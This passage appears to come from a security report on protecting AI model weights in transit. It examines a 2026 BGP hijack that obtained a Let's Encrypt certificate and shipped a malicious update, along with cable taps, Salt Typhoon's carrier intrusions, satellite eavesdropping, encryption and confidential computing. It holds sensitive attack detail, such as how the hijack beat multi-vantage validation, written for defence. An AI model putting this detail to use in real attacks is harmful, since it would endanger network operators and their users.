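Virtualizor's own report, *Security Incident* (2026), gives much the same account of events as Madory's *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor* (2026). The time of the certificate comes from Ipregistry's *A 33-Hour BGP Hijack Passed RPKI, Fooled Let's Encrypt, and Shipped Malware*.

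| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 August, 20:57 | A false route for 162.55.80.0/24 appears |
| 28 August, 21:30 | The attacker's certificate appears in public logs |
| 29 August, 08:44 | Hetzner announces the same /24, and the diversion stops within minutes |
| 29 August, from about 14:10 | Hetzner withdraws its /24 |
| 29 August, 19:55 | The false route returns |
| 30 August, 05:45 | Hetzner announces the /24 again, and the false route disappears |
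| 30 August, 06:10 | Routing is back to normal everywhere |

Hetzner normally announced these addresses only as part of a /16, so every router that accepted the false route for the smaller block preferred it. Origin validation did not stop the false route, because the route listed Hetzner as the origin and Hetzner's ROA allowed blocks as small as a /24.

Virtualizor estimated how far the attacker's false route spread using data from 368 networks that feed RIPE's route collectors. Every ten minutes, it counted how many of them preferred that route. The median was 266, or 72%, while a wave was active. All 368 carried the false route at some point.

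The route kept dropping out and coming back, though, especially in the first wave. In Virtualizor's data, more than 100 of the networks followed it at only 26 of the 71 ten-minute marks in that wave, compared with 53 of 59 in the second. On average, about 28% of the networks followed it over the 33 hours. Virtualizor warns that these counts may be too low in the hours between the collectors' full records.

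Hetzner announced its own /24, as YouTube had done in 2008, and this worked quickly because Hetzner's route had the shorter path. But Hetzner took almost 12 hours to act, and Virtualizor had to report the hijack and escalate repeatedly. Ipregistry also criticises Hetzner for withdrawing the /24 that afternoon, presumably because the false route was no longer being announced. The attacker returned about five and a half hours later. After the second wave, Hetzner left its /24 in place.

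Nobody has publicly identified the attacker. The false announcement came through NexonHost, a Romanian hosting network. Madory suggests that NexonHost may itself be a victim, either of a break-in or of a customer who exploited gaps in its security. The carrier that passed the route on did not answer a request for comment from the news site Ars Technica, according to a message on a mailing list run by RIPE (2026). The motive is also unclear. One engineer on the RIPE list saw no financial gain in so much effort, and another thought the harm would fall on smaller hosting companies and their customers.

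### What the malicious update did

A Virtualizor installation received the malicious package only if it checked for updates while its network was using the false route and then finished the download. The update software connected over TLS, so the connection would have failed with an error if the attacker had not had a valid certificate.

The package gave the attacker full control of the host. AlbaHost, a hosting company, found the package's changes on 5 of its 34 hosts. According to Ipregistry's summary, the changes AlbaHost described included a program that restarted with the machine, a new user account and a key for logging in as administrator.

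Virtualizor believes the package reached only "a handful of servers". It cannot list them because the attacker's machine answered the diverted requests, which left no trace in Virtualizor's own logs. The company therefore asked every customer to check for signs of the malware. AlbaHost's five hosts alone would account for "a handful", so the true number may be higher than Virtualizor's estimate suggests.

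The diverted addresses also included the site where customers log in and pay. Anyone who logged in during the hijack may have given the attacker a password, and their browser would have shown no warning. Virtualizor told these customers to change their passwords and cancelled the login sessions from that period. It has not reported any misuse of a captured password.

### How a certificate authority checks a domain

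Let's Encrypt issues free certificates automatically. It can use the method described earlier, asking the applicant to place a particular value on the domain's website, then looking up the domain in the DNS and connecting to check whether the value is there.

This test, known as domain validation, shows only that the applicant controls whatever machine the authority reaches. The authority's requests follow the same BGP routes as other traffic, so in the Virtualizor case they would reach the attacker's server even if DNS gave the correct address. A single certificate covered 26 domain names, including those of the update server and the billing site.

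Authorities use this method because it is cheap and needs no human judgment. They could ask for company documents or telephone the applicant, but that would be slow for the many sites that need certificates. Forged documents can also fool people, as the 2025 hijack of LACNIC's addresses showed.

Researchers at Princeton University had demonstrated the weakness by 2017, in *Using BGP to Acquire Bogus TLS Certificates*. They also proposed that the certificate authority repeat the check from several places on the internet. A Hacker News commenter recalls this defence as "Multiple Vantage Point Verification". Let's Encrypt became the first authority to adopt it, in 2020. Thieves exploited the weakness in the KLAYswap case in 2022. In an analysis that Madory quotes, the Princeton group blamed "the false trust that TLS places in the routing infrastructure" rather than any flaw in TLS.

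In 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, the industry body that sets the rules for certificate authorities, began requiring all of them to run checks from several places.

### Why checks from several places did not stop it

Checking from several places works well against a hijack that affects only part of the internet. For example, if the false route covers an address block the same size as the genuine one, some of the authority's requests will probably reach the attacker and others the true owner. The authority then receives conflicting answers and refuses to issue the certificate.

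In the Virtualizor hijack, no genuine /24 competed with the false one, so any network that accepted the false route sent its traffic to the attacker. This left much less room for Let's Encrypt's checks to disagree. Let's Encrypt checked from five places, one main and four remote, and needed a quorum of them to agree. In Madory's account, the hijack had spread so far that the attacker controlled the whole quorum.

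A rough calculation shows how little protection five checks give against so wide a hijack. If each had an independent 72% chance of following the false route, the chance that all five did so would be:

0.72 × 0.72 × 0.72 × 0.72 × 0.72 ≈ 0.19

That is about one in five, and the attacker would have a better chance of reaching a smaller quorum. With seven places, the chance of fooling all of them falls to about one in ten. Real networks share carriers, so their routes are not independent, and neither figure is an estimate of what happened. Virtualizor counted 214 of the 368 networks following the false route at 21:30, when the certificate appeared in the logs.

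Let's Encrypt does not seem to have published an account of the incident, so it isn't known which of its five requests reached the attacker. In October 2026, Let's Encrypt (2026) announced two more remote validation points, citing protection against BGP attacks and a new rule. *What Let's Encrypt's two new validation points mean* (Owen, 2026) explains that, from 15 December 2026, the rule requires every public certificate authority to check from at least five remote points, spread across the regions of at least two regional internet registries. Let's Encrypt planned to start using six on 10 November.

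The extra checks make it more likely that at least one will reach the real server during a partial hijack, but they help much less when nearly every network accepts the false route. Both Madory and an engineer on the RIPE list therefore focus more on how far the false route spread: if Hetzner's ROA had allowed only the /16, many networks would have rejected the /24, and Let's Encrypt would probably have refused the certificate.

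### Signed updates

Code signing could still have kept the malicious package from being installed. A software company can sign each update with a private key that it keeps off its public servers, and build the matching public key into the product. The product then rejects any package without a valid signature, including one from a hijacker who has a valid TLS certificate but not the signing key.

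Virtualizor's update software did not check signatures at the time. The company released a new version on 1 September with a tool that scans for the malware, but Ipregistry noted that signing was still listed as future work. Other vendors in the same business already signed their files. *Download security*, from the maker of the widely used hosting control panel cPanel, describes checking distributed files against signatures, or against fingerprints in a signed file, so that a compromised download server or connection cannot corrupt them.

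Signing updates does not protect a password typed into a fake billing site, and a hijacker can still stop an update from arriving. It also depends on how well the company guards the signing key. On 2 November 2026, an attacker used stolen credentials to send a malicious script through the update system of cPGuard, a security product for web servers, according to OPSSHIELD's *cPGuard security advisory* (2026). The attacker did not need a false route. Signatures can stop this kind of attack too, but only if the stolen credentials do not also let the attacker sign packages.

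Of the controls discussed here, signing would probably have protected Virtualizor's customers best. It would have worked however far the hijack spread, and whether or not Hetzner, Let's Encrypt or anyone else noticed in time.

### Public certificate logs

Certificate authorities record the certificates they issue in public logs, a system called certificate transparency. A domain's owner can watch the logs, or pay a service to do so, and investigate any certificate it did not request.

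The attacker's certificate was in the logs 33 minutes after the false route appeared, and more than 11 hours before Hetzner's first countermeasure. Virtualizor has not said when it first noticed the hijack or whether it was watching the logs. Only Hetzner and the other networks could restore the route, but an alert at 21:30 might have led Virtualizor to contact Hetzner sooner. The company could also have tried pointing its domain names at servers outside the diverted block, if its DNS servers were still reachable.

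Evidence of other attacks of this kind has appeared in the logs. In October 2026 it emerged that attackers had broken into the registries for the national domains of Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hijack Three ccTLDs to Obtain Google Certificates*). They changed DNS records rather than BGP routes, but the certificate authorities' validation checks still went to the attackers' servers. The logs contained 32 unauthorised certificates linked to the attacks, according to CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates*.

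OpenNET's *Компрометация регистраторов 3 доменных зон, позволила получить TLS-сертификаты к сервисам Google* (2026) reports that Google had the certificates for its own domains revoked and also blocked them in its Chrome browser. A block in Chrome would not have protected Virtualizor's update software, which is not a browser.

A domain owner who doesn't monitor certificate logs can miss a false certificate for a long time. In 2023 the operators of jabber.ru, a Russian messaging service with servers at Hetzner and Linode in Germany, found that someone had been using certificates from Let's Encrypt to intercept its users' encrypted connections. *Encrypted traffic interception on Hetzner and Linode targeting the largest Russian XMPP* (ValdikSS, 2023) reports that the operators noticed only because one of the certificates expired and the interceptor failed to replace it. The certificates would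 have been visible in the logs from the start.

Log monitoring is therefore better at shortening an attack than preventing one. A malicious update can install in seconds, and revoking the certificate afterwards does not remove the malware.

### Limits on who may issue a certificate

A domain's owner can also publish a DNS record, called a CAA record, that lists the authorities allowed to issue certificates for the domain. Every public authority must check it. A basic CAA record might not have helped Virtualizor. The attacker applied to Let's Encrypt, and if the company used Let's Encrypt itself, the record would have listed that authority.

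A stricter form ties the permission to one customer account at the authority. An attacker who diverts the check still fails, because the application comes from the wrong account. In a Hacker News comment on the jabber.ru case, the standard's author wrote that the attacker would need the private key to the owner's account or would have to coerce the authority. Let's Encrypt already honours the stricter form, and another Hacker News commenter expects all authorities to support it by March 2027.

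The authority has to read the record over the internet too, so a hijacker who also diverts requests to the domain's DNS servers could answer with a false record or claim that none exists. DNSSEC, which signs DNS records, guards against this. It helps less when an attacker controls the registry, as in the October case, because the registry vouches for the keys that the signatures depend on. Virtualizor does not state in its report whether its DNS servers were in the diverted block, so it is hard to know whether a strict record alone would have stopped the certificate.

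These controls are often difficult because a company has to set up every one of them before a hijack, for every domain its machines trust, including its suppliers' domains. The DNS record itself takes little effort to publish, and signing and log monitoring are established practice.

### What the hijack implies for weights

No public report names an AI developer among the victims. One could still have been affected, since Virtualizor cannot list the affected machines, but this is unlikely. Virtualizor's customers are mostly companies that rent out small virtual servers, whereas frontier developers train and serve their models in their own data centres and those of the largest cloud providers.

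No one has reported that the attacker captured a large file in transit. The hijack gave the attacker control of hosts, and someone who controls a host can usually read the disks and memory of the virtual machines on it. If one of those machines had been running an AI model, the attacker could have read its weights even though they had never crossed the diverted route. The attacker would still have had to find the weights and copy them out, and there are separate defences against that.

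This makes timing much easier for the attacker than in the earlier example of a 19-minute transfer between data centres, because an update check lasts seconds and machines run these checks regularly and automatically. The false route in August came and went, so it would have been a poor way to record an entire 1.4-terabyte file, but it stayed up long enough to deliver an update. But the attacker had little control over which customers checked for updates, so someone seeking a particular developer's weights could not count on that developer being among them.

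An AI developer's exposure to an attack like this depends largely on its suppliers. Its own domains may have strict records and constant monitoring, but its machines also download software from other companies, any of which might have a loosely protected domain and unsigned updates. Anthropic's rule that staff devices run only approved software could block an altered update if the system checks each file rather than just the program's name. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published which outside software runs on the machines holding its weights, or which suppliers sign their updates.

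## What have wiretaps, compromised carrier routers and satellite interception collected?

Wiretaps, compromised carrier routers and satellite interception have collected mostly phone calls, messages, emails, records of who contacted whom, and the passwords of network administrators. None of the public accounts below mentions model weights. None of these methods requires a false route. A case that came to light in 2013 is the closest precedent for stealing weights from a private backbone.

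### The taps between Google's and Yahoo's data centres

In October 2013 the US press revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) had secretly broken into the links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres around the world. *NSA Infiltrates Links to Yahoo, Google Data Centers Worldwide, Snowden Documents Say* (Gellman and Soltani, 2013) drew on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The NSA ran the project, code-named MUSCULAR, with its British counterpart, GCHQ. According to DW's *NSA 'hacked Google, Yahoo data'* (2013), MUSCULAR let the two agencies intercept data on the fibre-optic cables that the companies used.

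The tap on Google's and Yahoo's data centre links collected around 181 million records in 30 days, or about six million a day, according to one document dated 9 January 2013. The records included metadata, such as who had emailed whom, as well as text, audio and video, according to TechRadar's *NSA reportedly broke into Google, Yahoo data center links to collect info*. The NSA didn't keep everything. The tap's British operators let it contribute 100,000 search terms, the Washington Post reported, more than twice as many as it used in PRISM, a programme for obtaining data from internet companies. The newspaper doubted that even this many terms could account for millions of records a day, so it is unclear how the agencies chose what to keep.

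Search terms work well on messages, which contain names and addresses. A weight file is almost entirely numbers, so a filter built for email would probably discard it. The leaked figures are also given in records rather than bytes, so it is hard to judge whether the agencies could have kept a file of a terabyte or more. The documents do establish that a government could tap the private links of two of the world's largest internet companies for long enough to collect from them routinely.

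The agencies could read the data because much of it was unencrypted. Google encrypted the connection between a user and the edge of its network, but removed that encryption before sending data between its own sites. A sketch in a leaked NSA slide showed where the public internet met Google's internal cloud. Gellman and Soltani write that two engineers with close ties to Google "exploded in profanity" when they saw it.

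Google's chief legal officer said the company was "outraged at the lengths to which the government seems to have gone" (Democracy Now!, *NSA Secretly Breaking Into Google, Yahoo Data Links*, 2013). Google had already begun to encrypt the links between its data centres. Yahoo promised in November 2013 to do the same and announced in spring 2014 that it had finished. A tap in the same place today should therefore collect mostly encrypted data, both on these networks and on others with similar encryption, such as AWS's.

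Unlike most attackers, the two agencies also belonged to governments with long experience of tapping cables and legal power over many of the companies that run them. A government that wanted an American developer's weights would need its own access, which is easier to get where a cable crosses its territory. Long routes cross several countries, as Microsoft's example of a request from London to Tokyo showed.

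### What Salt Typhoon took from telephone carriers

Carriers own much of the fibre and many of the routers that connect other companies' networks. Someone who controls those routers can copy passing traffic without physical access to a cable. Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese government, broke into at least nine major US telephone and internet providers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, according to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026). The breaches became public in autumn 2024.

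The group targeted people more than companies. It went after the phones of senior politicians, including Donald Trump and JD Vance, and reached the systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps, according to Defense One's *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (2026). Carriers must be able to copy a customer's communications when a court orders it, so these systems would interest any intelligence service.

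The fullest official account is *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide to Feed Global Espionage* (2025), an advisory from the NSA, other US agencies and agencies in 12 other countries. The activity it describes only partly overlaps with Salt Typhoon, so some details may concern other groups. The intruders focused on major carriers' large backbone routers and the routers that connect carriers to their customers. They also targeted government, transport, hotel and military networks.

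The advisory reports as fact that the intruders recorded traffic from particular customers' networks and commonly captured login details this way. It then lists other information they "may target", including user content, subscriber records, network diagrams and stored passwords. In the one intrusion it describes at length, the intruders were probably trying to collect network administrators' logins, which were only weakly protected. Defenders stopped them before they could go further.

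The intruders had "considerable success" exploiting publicly known flaws that carriers could have fixed. Investigators had not seen them use a previously unknown flaw, but the agencies say they often don't know how an intrusion began.

### How long the intruders stayed

The campaign had been running since at least 2021, about three years before it became public. CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, describes the aim as "persistent, long-term access" in an advisory based on investigations up to July 2025. Neither agency says how long the intruders stayed in each carrier's network.

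The intruders stayed so long partly because they kept several ways back into a network. They also broke into mail servers and administrators' accounts to learn whether anyone had noticed them, so a carrier that removed one foothold could alert them to protect the others. The agencies advise defenders to identify, as far as possible, everything the intruders can reach, and then cut it all off at once.

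T-Mobile did better than most carriers because early detection largely spared it a wider breach. Its security team spent months looking for suspicious activity in 2024, then traced the intruders to a system in a data centre in Bellevue, Washington. The company's security chief and three colleagues went there and cut the cable, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026).

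Sources count different things when they estimate the campaign's size. Gallagher counts nine major US carriers that the group breached. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported a warning from the FBI and its partners that the group had targeted more than 200 US companies in a campaign spanning 80 countries. SC Media wrote in August 2026 of "hundreds of companies" compromised. A company can be a target without losing data, so the larger numbers are weak evidence of how much the group collected.

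### What investigators added in 2026

Gallagher reported in November 2026 that the US government had received a detailed warning two years before the breaches came to light. The warning came in a study that CISA commissioned and then kept from the public for four years. The study, finished in June 2022, found "major structural vulnerabilities" in US telephone networks and concluded that the networks "can be readily compromised from anywhere in the world".

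Senator Ron Wyden, who had pressed for the study's release, argues that publishing it earlier would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the breaches. That may be too hopeful. One of the weaknesses the study described was in SS7, an old protocol that phone networks use to exchange instructions about calls and texts. Two former officials told Gallagher that the group did not get into the carriers through SS7, although one said it had used the protocol for early reconnaissance. Fixing SS7 alone would not have kept the group out, but broader standards might have.

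In a second inquiry, *Stranger Pings* (2026), the US House Select Committee on China found that the Chinese state-owned carriers China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom still had equipment and network connections in the United States, years after regulators had revoked or refused their licences to offer certain services. China Mobile's US company alone listed 39 entries for network sites, across 27 facilities. Defense One reports that, according to the committee, these sites connected the company to carrier backbones and to private networks that major US technology companies use.

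A carrier with equipment in the same building as another company can more easily try to read that company's traffic, though sharing a building gives it neither the right nor the means to do so. Outsiders may also struggle to tell afterwards whether anything happened. China Telecom's US subsidiary kept no traffic-flow records of its own, so its staff could not determine whether the parent company had changed routes involving equipment in the United States.

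The committee's evidence about Salt Typhoon itself is weaker. Over four days in September 2024, a China Mobile network appeared at least 192 times in routes to servers that CISA had linked to the group. Large carriers relay traffic for many other networks and can unknowingly have criminals and spies as customers. The committee accepts that the routes do not definitively tie China Mobile to the campaign, and it does not accuse the company's US employees of taking part.

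It also counted nearly 109,000 incidents between January 2018 and May 2025, about 40 a day, in which networks linked to China or Hong Kong announced US addresses without permission. The committee labels them high-confidence hijacks but concedes that some may have come from mistakes or poor management, so this count needs the same caution as the earlier monthly counts of hijacking networks.

China's embassy in Washington accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security". The state-run Global Times quoted Chinese experts who thought the report lacked a factual basis (Chen (2026), in *US Congress 'Salt Typhoon' report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence*). The committee did have its routing work checked in part by Cloudflare, a large network company, and by outside specialists it doesn't name. Their review supports the counts more than it supports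 any claim about motive.

### What a carrier's router could reveal about a weight transfer

When a developer rents a private line to copy a model to another company's cloud, the line may still run through a carrier's equipment, where an intruder could copy the traffic. The breaches of 2024 suggest that it would be unwise to rely on the carrier's security, as the developer does unless it encrypts the data.

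A large file would also be harder for an intruder to steal. Logins and call records take up very little space, whereas a copy of a 1.4-terabyte file would have to leave the carrier's network, and the carrier might notice. The NSA advisory warns, however, that the intruders hid stolen data among the heavy traffic of busy systems. It gives no volumes, so it doesn't show how much they could have removed unnoticed.

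The more likely danger is that a break-in at a carrier leads to one at the developer. The intruders used carriers' private connections with customers and other providers to move into those networks. They were also willing to take over devices whose owners did not interest them in order to reach those who did. An AI developer could therefore be attacked through a carrier, or a carrier's customer, that has nothing to do with AI.

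### Eavesdropping on satellites

Satellite traffic is much easier to intercept than traffic in a cable because the satellite broadcasts it. A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator and usually repeats whatever a ground station sends it. Its signal can cover an area thousands of kilometres across, and anyone in that area with a suitable dish can receive it.

In *Don't Look Up*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how much of this traffic an ordinary person could read. They put a motorised satellite television dish on the roof of a university building in San Diego and only received signals. Their itemised equipment comes to $650, although UC San Diego's article *The Sky is Full of Secrets* says $800. Before their work, people had generally assumed that only governments could afford interception on this scale.

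In August 2024 the researchers scanned all 39 satellites they could receive. They found 411 transponders, the parts of a satellite that each relay one band of signals, and recorded three to ten minutes from each. Over seven months they returned to some of them for longer recordings, and collected more than 3.7 terabytes of data in total.

Half of the links carried unencrypted internet traffic. Some of the results were:

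- **Phone calls and texts:** nine hours of T-Mobile traffic, from remote phone masts that connect by satellite, contained 2,711 customers' phone numbers along with texts and the sound of calls. Two minutes from the Mexican carrier TelMex held 142 conversations.
- **Company systems:** Walmart's Mexican stores were sending logins for their stock system, and internal emails, in plain text.
- **Government and infrastructure:** the researchers could see the locations of Mexican military aircraft, ships and vehicles, and repair orders from Mexico's state electricity company.

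Nearly all of people's web browsing used TLS or a similar protocol, so the researchers could not read the pages, though they could often see which sites people had looked up. The unprotected traffic came mostly from organisations' internal networks. Only 6% of the transponders that yielded internet traffic consistently used IPsec, a standard way to encrypt all traffic between two networks.

The study covers one location and one direction of traffic, from the central station to remote sites. Many of the victims were Mexican because of where the satellites pointed. The proportion of unencrypted links could be higher or lower elsewhere, but the NSA warned in 2022 that most such links were unencrypted.

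Price and lost capacity explain some of the gaps in encryption. Equipment makers may charge extra for it, and Panasonic, which provides internet access on aircraft, told the researchers that it could reduce capacity by 20–30%. Some emergency services deliberately leave it off because their priority is getting calls through. Other organisations wrongly believed they were encrypting their traffic. At KPU, an Alaskan phone company, an encrypted tunnel ended at the satellite modem, which left the satellite link unprotected.

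That last kind of failure could happen on any private link, including one that carries weights. A connection works just as well without encryption, and in the cases the researchers investigated, nothing alerted the operators that encryption was missing. T-Mobile, Walmart and KPU turned it on after the researchers contacted them, according to UC San Diego. A developer that relies on encryption needs to inspect its traffic periodically, because the settings may not match what the equipment is doing.

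### Two satellite attacks of a different kind

The best-known attack on a satellite network disrupted service rather than intercepting data. On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers got into the system that managed KA-SAT, a satellite internet service owned by the US company Viasat. They sent commands that knocked out tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Thousands of German wind turbines lost their remote monitoring. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia. Viasat found no evidence that the attackers had read customers' data.

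An attack like this would delay a company moving weights, but it would not give the attacker a copy. SC Media lists Viasat among Salt Typhoon's victims, but that was a separate intrusion.

In 2015 the security company Kaspersky reported that Turla, a Russian-speaking espionage group, had been collecting stolen data through commercial satellite internet links. Investigators can usually trace stolen data to a server and ask its host to shut it down. But the satellites broadcast this data over a very large area, and the group could receive it anywhere within that area, so tracing the data did not reveal their location.

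Turla stole the data by breaking into its victims' computers, and used satellites only to hide where it sent the data. Satellite links like these can carry documents and passwords, but they are so slow that a frontier model's weights would take a very long time to send.

### Would frontier weights ever travel by satellite?

They have little reason to use a geostationary one. The TelMex recording gives a rough idea of the speeds involved: 167 megabytes in two minutes, or about 11 million bits a second. At that rate, a 1.4-terabyte file would take:

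1,400,000 megabytes ÷ (167 megabytes ÷ 120 seconds) ≈ 1 million seconds

That is about 12 days, compared with 19 minutes over a 10-gigabit cable. Some satellite links are faster, and the San Diego equipment could search for signals of up to 70 million symbols a second. At that rate, if each symbol carried three bits, which is common, the transfer would still take about 15 hours, ignoring error correction and other customers' traffic.

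Places that need satellite links are poor places to run a frontier model. A ship or remote base without fibre is also unlikely to have 64 accelerators and the power to run them. A government that wanted a large model there could deliver the drives by hand, as OpenAI did for Los Alamos.

Staff logins are a more realistic concern. TLS should protect an employee who logs in from a plane, but the T-Mobile recordings show that a login code sent by text message could be exposed where the phone mast connects by satellite. The hardware security keys that Anthropic requires for access to weights remove the need for such codes.

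Plans to run AI models in orbit could eventually lead companies to send weights into space. The start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, in November 2025, and ran Google's small Gemma model on it. Google announced its own research project that month, with two test satellites due by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as data centres.

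Starcloud's test put no secrets at risk because anyone can download Gemma. A company that ran a closed model in orbit would have to load the weights before launch or send them up afterwards, and it would probably want to replace them every few months. Uploaded weights would be harder to intercept than the traffic in the San Diego study, because a geostationary relay rebroadcasts everything it receives, while an orbital data centre would keep the weights and send down only the model's answers. A receiver near the ground station or in the path of the beam could still pick up the upload, and satellites might pass the weights to one another. Encryption would matter at least as much as it does on a cable, since nobody can physically secure the route.

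### Who had access, and what they could read

| Case | What they could read | Who had access | What it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre taps, 2013 | Unencrypted traffic between sites | US and British intelligence | Access to long-distance fibre |
| Salt Typhoon | Calls, texts, call records and weakly protected logins | A group that US officials link to China | Control of carriers' routers and internal systems |
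| San Diego study | Unencrypted traffic on half of the links | University researchers | $650 of equipment and months of work |

The exposed traffic in all three cases was largely internal. Google, the carriers and Walmart each treated part of their network as private and protected it less than they would have on the public internet. Weights travel mostly on such networks, so a developer could make the same mistake.

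Satellite interception was the cheapest method, but it reached the links least suited to carrying weights. Reading backbone traffic took the resources of a state, which is consistent with RAND's OC4 class. Salt Typhoon falls somewhere between the two because it had government backing but got into carriers through flaws that a less capable group could also have used.

These are also only the cases that somebody revealed, so they would not include any tap that a government has kept secret. The public learned of the 2013 taps because a contractor leaked documents, and of the satellite traffic because academics went looking for it.

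## How well does encryption protect weights on a diverted or tapped path?

Good encryption makes a copied weight file useless to anyone without the key, whether the copy came from a false route, a tapped cable or a carrier's router. The ciphers that encrypt bulk data have no known practical break. Attackers are more likely to succeed against the steps around the cipher: how two machines agree on a key, how each checks the other's identity, and who can reach the weights before encryption or after decryption. Key agreement became more worrying in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed finding weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

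### What an observer sees at each layer

A cipher such as AES uses one secret key to turn data into ciphertext and back. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. An attacker therefore looks for another way to get the key, or for a place where the data is not encrypted.

A transfer of weights can have up to three layers of encryption, which cover different parts of the journey.

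| Layer | Where the protection starts and ends | What someone on the path still sees |
|---|---|---|
| Link encryption | Equipment at the two ends of one link | How much traffic the link carries, and when |
| TLS | The two servers | The servers' addresses, the amount sent and the timing |
| Encryption of the file | The machine that encrypts the file and the machine that receives the key | Whatever the other layers leave visible, but not the weights |

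Link encryption scrambles everything that crosses a cable, including the addresses on each packet, so a tap reveals little more than how busy the line is. But the equipment at each end decrypts the traffic, so anyone who has broken into that equipment can read it. On a leased line, the developer needs to encrypt with its own equipment at both ends so that the carrier handles only ciphertext.

TLS protects data all the way between two servers, whatever route it takes. An observer can still tell which machines are communicating, and can often read the server's name in the opening messages.

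As a last layer, the sender encrypts the weight file itself and keeps the key in a separate system, which releases it only to approved machines. Someone who defeated TLS, or broke into the storage server at the far end, would get a file they could not decrypt. But the key still has to reach the destination, and if it travels over a weakly protected connection, the file is no safer than that connection.

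### Recording traffic and posing as the destination

A passive attacker only records traffic. If the encryption isn't broken, the recording contains ciphertext, sizes and times. Encryption barely changes the size of a file, so a transfer of 1.4 terabytes could suggest a model with 2.8 trillion parameters at 4 bits each, or 0.7 trillion at 16 bits. The sender can obscure the file's size by splitting the transfer or adding dummy traffic.

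An active attacker can also delay, drop, change or answer packets. Changing encrypted data achieves little because TLS checks every piece for tampering and ends the connection if a check fails. To read the weights, the attacker must impersonate the destination when the connection begins. A false route brings the traffic to the attacker's machine, but the sender's software also requires a valid certificate. The Virtualizor attacker obtained one from a public certificate authority.

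That method fails if the developer's servers trust only the company's private certificate authority, which issues certificates only to its own machines. The developer can set this up because it controls the software on both ends of the transfer. Browsers, by contrast, trust a long list of public authorities because they have to connect to websites run by many different organizations. If a hijacker diverts a transfer and presents a Let's Encrypt certificate for the right domain name, a browser would accept it, but the sending server closes the connection before sending any weights because the certificate lacks the private authority's signature.

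Ordinary TLS authenticates only the server. Mutual TLS also requires the client to present a certificate and prove that it holds the matching private key. A stolen password alone would therefore not let an attacker pose as one of the developer's machines and download weights from the storage server. Mutual TLS also stops a hijacker from sitting in the middle with a separate connection to each side, because the hijacker would have to pass both checks.

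With both measures in place, a hijack can interrupt a transfer but should not expose the data. However, the private authority creates a new risk, because anyone who steals its signing key can impersonate any of the developer's servers, and no public log will record the false certificates. The protection also fails if someone leaves the software trusting public authorities as well, or turns off certificate checks to fix a fault. In its account of its 2025 protections, Anthropic mentions encryption only in a list of network controls and does not describe how its servers identify one another.

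### What RAND requires at each level

RAND (2024) sets rules for encrypting weights that build on one another as the security level rises:

- **SL1:** at least 128-bit encryption for weights in storage and on any untrusted network, such as the internet. RAND labels this "best effort".
- **SL2:** no plaintext weights on public or unencrypted channels, and encryption by default for network communications.
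- **SL3:** all the earlier rules, plus dedicated devices for weights and software interfaces that make them harder to copy.
- **SL4:** confidential computing "when available", and storage that resists eavesdropping, including simple attempts to pick up the signals that electronic equipment gives off.
- **SL5:** a completely isolated network for weights, except those in production use, and no back-up method for retrieving lost keys.

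Ordinary TLS meets the SL1 rule for transfers, so even a small company can comply. The higher levels mostly add requirements for the machines that send and receive the weights, and few for the ciphers. This emphasis makes sense because the agencies that tapped Google's links in 2013 did not have to break a cipher.

### Confidential computing

A machine normally has to decrypt the weights in its memory before it can run the model. Whoever controls the machine can read them there, as the Virtualizor attacker could have done on the hosts they took over. Confidential computing aims to prevent this by processing the data inside hardware that uses encryption to hide it from the rest of the machine and its operator.

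The weights arrive on the host as ciphertext. The protected hardware then produces a signed record of its identity and the software loaded on it, which is called attestation. The system that holds the key checks this record against an approved list and releases the key only if it matches. In a working design, a hijacker who posed as the destination would receive ciphertext and fail attestation, and an intruder on the genuine host could not read the weights either.

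The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about many of the measures for SL4 and SL5 but overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step. RAND considered it feasible in the near term but not ready for production in mid-2024.

The hardware has improved since then. Nvidia introduced confidential computing on its AI chips with the H100. A frontier model needs many chips, so the connections between them need protection too. In January 2026, Nvidia announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, as its first system to offer confidential computing across a whole rack. There is less evidence that developers protect their weights this way, and the measures Anthropic described in 2025 do not include confidential computing.

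The best-documented weakness of confidential computing is physical access. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published the TEE.fail attack on Intel and AMD server processors. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they extracted secret keys and used them to undermine attestation, including for Nvidia's protected GPUs. The attacker must be able to open the server, so the attack would not help a distant hijacker. It matters more when a developer's weights sit in another company's data centre, or in a country whose government can enter the building.

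Confidential computing also depends on the chip maker's keys and on the approved software. If that software has a flaw that lets a user copy the weights out, attestation will still succeed, because the software is the approved version.

### Can someone record weights now and decrypt them later?

An attacker who cannot decrypt a recorded transfer today can keep it and try later. A copy of a 1.4-terabyte transfer fits on one ordinary hard drive. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the NSA's December 2026 warning that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later. The quoted passage does not mention model weights, and no public evidence shows that anyone has recorded a transfer of them.

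The key exchange mainly determines whether an attacker can ever read recorded traffic. When two servers connect over TLS, they exchange public values that let each calculate the same secret key. An observer who sees only those values cannot calculate the key without solving a hard mathematical problem. If someone learns to solve it, they can use the public values in an old recording to recover the key and read everything in that connection.

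In TLS, the server signs part of the opening exchange to prove its identity. An attacker who can forge signatures can pose as the server in a new connection, but only while it is being set up and only if they can intercept it. Forging a signature years later does not help decrypt recorded traffic.

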